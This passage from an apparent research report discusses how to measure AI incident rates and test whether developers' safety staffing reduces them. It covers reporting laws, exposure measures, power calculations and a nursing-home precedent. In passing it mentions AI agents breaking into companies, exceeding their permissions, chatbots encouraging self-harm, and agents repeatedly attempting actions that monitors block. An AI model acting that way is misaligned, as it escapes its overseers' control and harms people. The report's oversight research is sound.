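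The state laws cover only a few large developers and very serious events. In California, for example, loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in by AI agents that hurt nobody might not qualify under that heading. A developer might go years without a reportable incident, which would leave researchers with too few incidents to compare.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither state requires the reports to be public. The EU does not require its authorities to combine or publish theirs. From 2027, California's emergency office must give the governor and legislature a yearly summary, but it will contain only anonymous totals. Researchers could use it to see whether reported incidents were becoming more common, but not to match incidents with a particular developer's staff.

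According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice asked developers to describe the chain of events behind a serious incident and analyse its root causes. An honest analysis would include any shortage of reviewers that contributed to the incident. Regulators could learn from such reports even if they never published them.

US companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission also have to disclose risks that matter to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues compared these filings with 1,901 incidents. The companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. The filings are public, but they mostly describe possible problems rather than past ones, so they cannot be used to count incidents.

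### What is missing for an incident rate

Researchers who want to compare developers' incident rates lack a shared definition of an incident, a known detection rate and a measure of exposure.

Definitions of an incident differ too much between these records to combine them safely. For example, a break-in at a company by an AI agent that causes no injury could count as an incident in a news-based database, fall outside California's law and appear twice in the OECD monitor.

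The share of incidents that reach a public database is unknown, and small differences between developers at each stage of reporting could greatly distort comparisons of their records. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages an event must pass before it appears in a public database. Someone must notice the harm, recognise AI's role, keep a record and tell others, and then the database must pick up the report and accept it. If 80% of one developer's incidents pass each stage, 26% reach the database (0.8⁶). If 70% of another's do, 12% reach it. The first developer would then have more than twice as many recorded incidents, even if both had the same number of actual incidents.

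The overlap method described earlier would not solve this, because the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor draw on many of the same news reports and so are not independent.

Mengesha and colleagues use US chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm to show why exposure matters. Records of such conversations in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. They also estimated how many of these conversations took place and how often the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

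| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching database records | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful responses per 100 conversations | 60 | 33 |

The number of records rose sixfold and more people received harmful responses, but the estimated rate of harmful responses per conversation fell by almost half.

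These estimates are rough. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the researchers applied that percentage to every chatbot in both years. They also used OpenAI's figures for how often its models responded well. After allowing for uncertainty, they estimated only a 59% probability that exposure had risen while the rate of harm had fallen. Because they assumed that every company's chatbot behaves like OpenAI's, their estimates can't be used to compare the safety of different companies' chatbots.

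### Choosing a measure of exposure

The best measure of exposure depends on the type of incident.

| Measure | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Harm to people who use a product | Treats occasional and heavy users alike |
| Conversations | Dangerous advice | A conversation may have two messages or thousands |
| Tokens, the pieces of text a model processes | The total amount of model activity | Models can use very different amounts of text for the same task |
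| Agent-hours | Harm by agents that act on computer systems | Some agents do far more in an hour than others |
| Training runs | Failures during training | Runs are few and differ enormously in size |

The choice of denominator can change which developer has the higher incident rate. For example, developers X and Y might each have four incidents in which agents exceed their permissions. X has 100 million users and 2 million agent-hours, while Y has 10 million users and 8 million agent-hours. Y's rate is ten times X's per user, but only a quarter of X's per agent-hour. Agent-hours are the better choice here, because people who only chat with a model add to the user count but create no opportunity for this kind of incident.

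Developers can count tokens automatically, but the total can rise without any increase in useful work. If a new model writes twice as much text while reasoning about the same tasks and causes the same number of incidents, its incident rate per token halves even though it is no safer.

Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents working at once implies about 720,000 agent-hours a day. Measuring incidents per agent-hour has the opposite problem, because the rate rises when models become faster. If a new model takes twice as many actions in an hour and each action is as risky as before, the rate doubles. Measuring incidents per action avoids this, but gives opening a document the same weight as deleting a database.

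An hour in a sealed test environment is also less dangerous than an hour with access to the internet or customers' accounts. Researchers would therefore need agent-hours broken down by what the agents could access, as the earlier comparison of two engineering organisations separated low-risk from high-risk work. For training incidents, they could count the hours agents spend in practice environments rather than training runs, because one large run may give a model far more opportunities to cause harm than dozens of small ones.

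## What study would show whether AI developers' staffing predicts incidents?

No published study appears to have tested whether an AI developer's staffing predicts its incidents. The closest research covers only the incidents. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues studied AI incidents at work and identified those that misaligned AI had caused. They also surveyed 197 developers about how work tasks should be exposed to AI, but did not ask who was on their teams. Richards and colleagues did not measure the workforce either.

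A good study needs companies' own staffing records, because the figures researchers can buy today are rough. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) used a commercial database of workforce profiles to follow 5,414 firms every month from January 2021 to June 2025. Its headcounts correlated at 0.76 with those in company filings, but yearly changes in headcount correlated at only 0.58. A study that compares each company with itself over time relies on those changes. If the filings were exact and the errors in the profiles random, the estimated effect would shrink to about a third of its true size (0.58² ≈ 0.33), so a true 20% reduction in incidents would appear as about 7%.

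### Too few companies

Suppose researchers had perfect staffing figures for five developers and compared the two best-staffed with the other three. There are ten ways to pick two companies from five, so chance alone would give the best-staffed pair the lowest incident rates one time in ten. An exact test, which compares the result with every possible grouping, therefore cannot give a p-value below 0.1. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if staffing had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Recording more incidents at the same five companies would not lower this minimum.

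Ranking the five companies instead of splitting them gives 120 possible orders. If the staffing and safety rankings matched perfectly, the two-sided p-value would be about 0.017, but swapping two neighbouring companies in one ranking would raise it to 0.083. Even a perfect match could have other causes, because the company with the most safety staff may also have the weakest models or the fewest users. Five companies are too few to adjust for such differences.

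The number of companies will not grow much either. In Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have to meet the strictest duties.

### How many incidents a study needs

The number of incidents limits what any design can detect. If two groups have equal exposure and $D$ incidents between them, the standard error of the log rate ratio is roughly $2/\sqrt{D}$. For an 80% chance of detecting a true rate ratio $RR$ at the usual 5% threshold, the total must be about

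$$D = \frac{4(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{(\ln RR)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power.

| True rate ratio | Incidents needed in both groups together |
|---|---|
| 3 | 26 |
| 2 | 65 |
| 1.5 | 191 |
| 1.25 | 630 |

The last row is the same comparison as a 20% reduction, since 1/1.25 is 0.8. Its incident count is about twice the 313 in the earlier training example, because 313 incidents would give only an even chance of detecting the effect.

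Real studies would usually need more incidents. If only a tenth of the exposure took place under poor staffing, the 4 in the formula would become 1/(0.1 × 0.9), or about 11, and detecting a doubled rate would take about 181 incidents. If single faults often set off several incidents, so that the variance of the incident count was twice its mean, all the required numbers of incidents would double.

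If five developers each had three serious incidents a year, it would take more than four years to record 65 incidents and more than 12 to record 191. Researchers would therefore have to count near misses as well. The agent actions that Anthropic's monitors block could provide many near misses. But one agent might attempt the same forbidden action hundreds of times, so researchers should count separate episodes rather than blocked actions.

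### Following teams from month to month

For most incidents, the better unit of analysis is a team in a given month. Staffing changes within a team whenever someone resigns, goes on leave or moves to another project, and researchers can check whether incidents become more common afterwards. Anthropic's temporary transfer of product engineers, for example, must have left some teams with fewer people and others with more.

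Training runs are a better unit for problems that arise during training. Researchers could compare the hours that qualified people spent checking each run's practice environments with the faults that later emerged in that run. To study decisions about what to release, they could compare model releases, measuring staffing before each release and counting incidents over a fixed period afterwards, such as 90 days. Releases are the hardest to study because there are so few. If five developers each released six models a year, two years would yield only 60 releases.

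Dividing a company's data by team and month makes the comparison fairer but does not add incidents, so the numbers in the table still apply. The confidence intervals must allow for the similarity between months from the same team.

### The records each company would need

| Field | What to record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hours by role | Hours spent on defined tasks, such as reviewing agents' actions | Payroll and project systems |
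| Credentials | Degrees, certificates and results of practical tests | Human resources |
| Experience | Months on this team and system, earlier work on similar faults | Human resources, code-review logs |
| Turnover | Dates and reasons for arrivals, transfers and departures | Human resources |
| Training | Course version, date and later test results | Training managers |
| Exposure | Agent-hours, conversations or hours in practice environments | Computing logs |
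| Model capability | Model version and scores on a fixed set of tests | Evaluation teams, outside evaluators |
| Tool access | Whether agents could reach the internet, internal systems or customers' accounts | Security teams |
| Incidents | When each began, its severity and which teams' work contributed | Incident-response teams, regulators for the gravest |
| Near misses | Blocked actions and faults caught before they did harm | Monitoring systems, incident-response teams |
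| Means of detection | Who or what found each problem, and how much checking took place | Monitoring systems, incident-response teams |

Almost all of the data for such a study is inside the companies, usually in separate systems that nobody has linked. The hardest step is matching an incident to the right teams, because the mistake behind it may have happened months before anyone noticed.

The study should check staff credentials with a practical test. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026), which looked for machine-learning researchers at 403 consultancies, calls CVs a noisy signal of competence. It also invited eight consultancies to a work trial, and five earned at least a conditional recommendation for technical AI safety work. AI developers could use the planted-flaw test suggested earlier.

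### The analysis plan

For team $i$ at company $c$ in month $t$, the researchers could fit a Poisson or negative binomial model of the number of recorded incidents, with expected value $\mu_{it}$:

$$\log \mu_{it} = \log E_{it} + \log d_{it} + a_i + m_{ct} + \beta S_{i,t-1} + \gamma H_{it}$$

1. $E_{it}$ is the risk adjustment. It is the number of incidents that an average team would have had with the same agent-hours, models and tool access.
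2. $d_{it}$ is the team's detection rate.
3. $a_i$ is a separate baseline for each team, which removes lasting differences between teams and between companies.
4. $m_{ct}$ is a company effect for each month. It removes anything that affects all of a company's teams at once, such as a new model or a stricter monitor.
5. $S_{i,t-1}$ is staffing in the previous month, here the qualified review hours per 1,000 agent-hours. Measured as a logarithm to base 2, it rises by one unit when review hours double.
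6. $H_{it}$ is the number of incidents the team had in the three months before that staffing was measured, in case managers hired people because of them.

The main result is $\beta$. A value of −0.22 would mean that teams had about 20% fewer incidents after their review hours doubled ($e^{-0.22} \approx 0.80$).

Experienced staff may give agents less access, which would make $E_{it}$ part of the effect of staffing. To avoid adjusting away that part of the effect, the researchers should also run the model with expected incidents calculated from the access agents had before the study began.

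Outside testers could estimate a team's detection rate by planting harmless violations in its real work. If the team caught 30 of 50, its estimated detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 74%. The final interval for $\beta$ has to include that uncertainty. The planted violations also have to be about as hard to spot as real ones, which is difficult to arrange for failures nobody has seen before.

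The researchers should publicly name one main staffing measure, one time lag and one outcome before they see any data, and treat every other analysis as exploratory. With ten staffing measures, three lags and two outcomes, they could run 60 analyses, and about three would pass the 5% significance threshold by chance even if staffing had no effect.

Two further checks would help to reveal a link that is not causal. The first is whether next month's staffing predicts this month's incidents. Later staffing cannot affect earlier incidents, so if it predicts them, managers are probably reacting to the incidents or to the danger behind them. The second is whether review hours predict events that reviewers cannot prevent, such as power cuts at a data centre. If they do, something else about the teams probably explains the link.

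Even with these checks, a team could lose staff and face harder work in the same month for a reason nobody recorded. Assigning extra reviewers at random, as suggested earlier, would deal with this much better than any adjustment.

### Which result would count against a staffing effect

The researchers also have to decide in advance the smallest effect that would matter. Suppose they choose a 20% reduction in incidents when review hours double. If the 95% confidence interval for the rate ratio ran from 0.91 to 1.10, it would exclude a reduction of that size, which would be evidence against a useful effect of review hours. An interval from 0.6 to 1.5 would leave the question open, although both results would be reported as "no significant effect".

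Ruling out an effect takes as much data as finding one. If doubling review hours had no effect, a study with doubled hours for half of its exposure would need about 630 incidents to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 20% reduction in incidents.

The study would also fail to support a staffing effect if the reduction in incidents disappeared after correcting for detection, or if it was just as strongly associated with next month's staffing. But a clear negative result for review hours would apply only to review hours, since experience or the power to stop a release could still matter.

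### A precedent in US nursing homes

The Affordable Care Act already requires US nursing homes to report the hours of the people who care for residents, using payroll and other auditable records. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, collects these reports through its Payroll-Based Journal. According to CMS's *Staffing Data Submission Payroll Based Journal (PBJ)*, reporting became compulsory in July 2016, and homes must file within 45 days of the end of each quarter. Since November 2017, CMS has published each home's daily number of residents and paid hours for every type of nursing staff, so anyone can work out nursing hours per resident.

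CMS's *Electronic Staffing Data Submission Payroll-Based Journal Long-Term Care Facility Policy Manual* (2025) requires homes to give every worker an identifier that does not include their name and to mark who is a contractor. Homes report people under their main role, but can split the hours of a nurse who manages a unit in the morning and works on the floor in the afternoon. They exclude meal breaks, leave and time spent on training courses. They also exclude unpaid work, so a salaried nurse who works ten hours but is paid for eight is recorded as working eight. That rule would suit AI developers badly, because the record would omit engineers' unpaid overtime just when a team was most stretched.

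According to the Texas Health Care Association, the Journal replaced the staffing section of a form that homes completed at their annual inspection. Homes stopped filling in that section in June 2018, according to AAPC, a US body that trains and certifies medical coders. A yearly form could not show how staffing varied during the week. *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* (Williams, Zheng and White, 2019) used daily returns from about 15,650 homes and found that staffing was 17% lower at weekends, and registered-nurse staffing 38% lower.

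The returns also let researchers link staffing to outcomes on a larger scale than any voluntary survey could. *Staffing Patterns in US Nursing Homes During COVID-19 Outbreaks* used data on the daily shifts of 3.6 million workers a year at 15,518 homes, and weekly counts of infections and deaths.

The data still contain many errors. *CMS's Processes Were Not Effective in Ensuring the Accuracy of Staffing Information* (2026), an audit by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covered registered nurses' hours for March 2024. In 45 of 100 sampled items, nursing homes had reported hours that their records did not support. The auditors estimated that unsupported hours made up 5% of the total and affected 42% of the nurses. HHS OIG had earlier described CMS's process for ensuring the reliability of nurse data as robust, so a process that looks sound may still let errors through.

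A random error of 5% in reported staffing would do limited damage to a study. The error would be more serious if the homes with the fewest nurses overstated their staffing the most, because their shortages would then look smaller than they were.

The definition of turnover caused a larger problem. The turnover rate that CMS publishes for each nursing home leaves out anyone who worked fewer than 120 hours in their first 90 days. Petterson, Winter and colleagues (2026) found in *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* that by 2022–2023 this rule excluded 45% of newly hired nursing staff. When they included everyone, only 30% of homes stayed in the same tenth of the turnover ranking. Yet the two versions of the rate predicted quality of care about equally well. For both, a rate one standard deviation higher was associated with about 8% higher odds that a long-stay resident would need more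 help with daily activities. A poor definition can therefore mislead people comparing individual homes without doing much harm to research on all of them.

Petterson and colleagues could test the official definition only because CMS publishes records for individual workers. If a regulator collected only a turnover rate from each AI developer, researchers could not do the same check.

### What developers already have to do

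The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to a rule on AI developers' staffing. It is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers that sign it promise to give the people who manage severe risks enough staff, money, information and computing power, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute.

The Code is more specific about the teams that test models for dangerous abilities, which must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. Its examples of suitable qualifications are a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, having designed a recognised test, and three years' work in the field. It also calls for "adequate staffing" and suggests at least 20 working days for most tests.

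These are reasonable guesses about what makes a good tester, but, as with the NRC's proposed degree rule, the Code cites no evidence that people with these qualifications miss fewer dangers. The study outlined above could test whether they do.

A developer can meet the Code's rule on responsibilities by, among other steps, assigning risk monitoring to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. A company that put one executive in charge of both research and safety, as OpenAI reportedly did, would need to give the monitoring role to someone else or satisfy the rule another way.

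None of this gives researchers a usable staffing figure. The Code sets no minimum number of people or hours, so a developer with two testers and one with fifty could both call their staffing adequate. Developers must describe their testing teams' resources to the EU's AI Office, and they must normally update the report every six months for their most capable models. But the reports are about models rather than teams, and developers only have to publish summaries where necessary.

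Audits do not fill the gap. The Code calls for an internal audit function or equivalent, with outside assurance "as appropriate", and lets developers take outside evaluators' word that the evaluators have enough staff. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires organisations to decide what competence their staff need and keep evidence of it, but sets no staffing level. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their internal governance but not to report staff numbers.

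The European Commission may be able to get further by asking developers for the staff hours behind their claims of adequate staffing. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including by requesting information. Someone would then have to check the answers, and the Code's chairs had already warned that the AI Office needed many more technical staff.

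### Confidentiality, relabelling and rapid change

Developers could object that staffing returns would reveal their plans. A competitor that saw 40 biologists join one team could guess what the next model was for. Developers could also object that incident records might show attackers where the defences are weak. With only five companies, removing their names would not hide much.

The best approach is for each company to keep its own records, run the same published analysis under an outside auditor's supervision, and release only its estimate and standard error. Suppose four companies report rate ratios of 0.70, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.90, each with a standard error of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale. Chance alone could explain any one of these results, but combining them gives a ratio of 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.97. The companies would have to agree beforehand to release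 whatever they found, since otherwise those with unfavourable results could withdraw.

Relabelling is harder to prevent. If regulators or journalists judge developers by their number of safety staff, managers have a reason to rename existing jobs. Suppose a company goes from 100 safety staff to 200, but 80 of the added 100 are existing employees with new titles. Its real safety staffing has risen by only 20%. If doubling the staff would cut incidents by 20%, this increase would cut them by about 6%, and researchers who relied on job titles would wrongly attribute that small fall to a doubling of staff.

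Counting hours on defined tasks would make staffing figures harder to exaggerate, because a review system can log who examined which agent's work and for how long. Managers could still tell people to click through reviews quickly, so the planted violations would also help check whether the logged hours reflected real review. Companies would have less reason to exaggerate if the figures went to researchers rather than into a public ranking.

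The most serious objection is that AI changes faster than incidents accumulate. Over a two-year study, developers might replace their models several times and hand much of the reviewing to automated monitors. Comparing teams at the same company in the same month solves part of this problem, because a new model used by every team would not distort the result.

It cannot stop the effect of staffing itself from changing. Extra reviewers might prevent many incidents in the first year and almost none in the second, once monitors catch the same mistakes. Researchers could test for this, but detecting that the rate ratio had changed by a factor of two between the first and second halves of a study would take about 261 incidents, four times as many as detecting a doubled rate. It is unrealistic to expect that many serious incidents, though a study of near misses may be feasible. If developers filed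 a quarterly return indefinitely, like the one nursing homes file, researchers could repeat the test as the technology changed.
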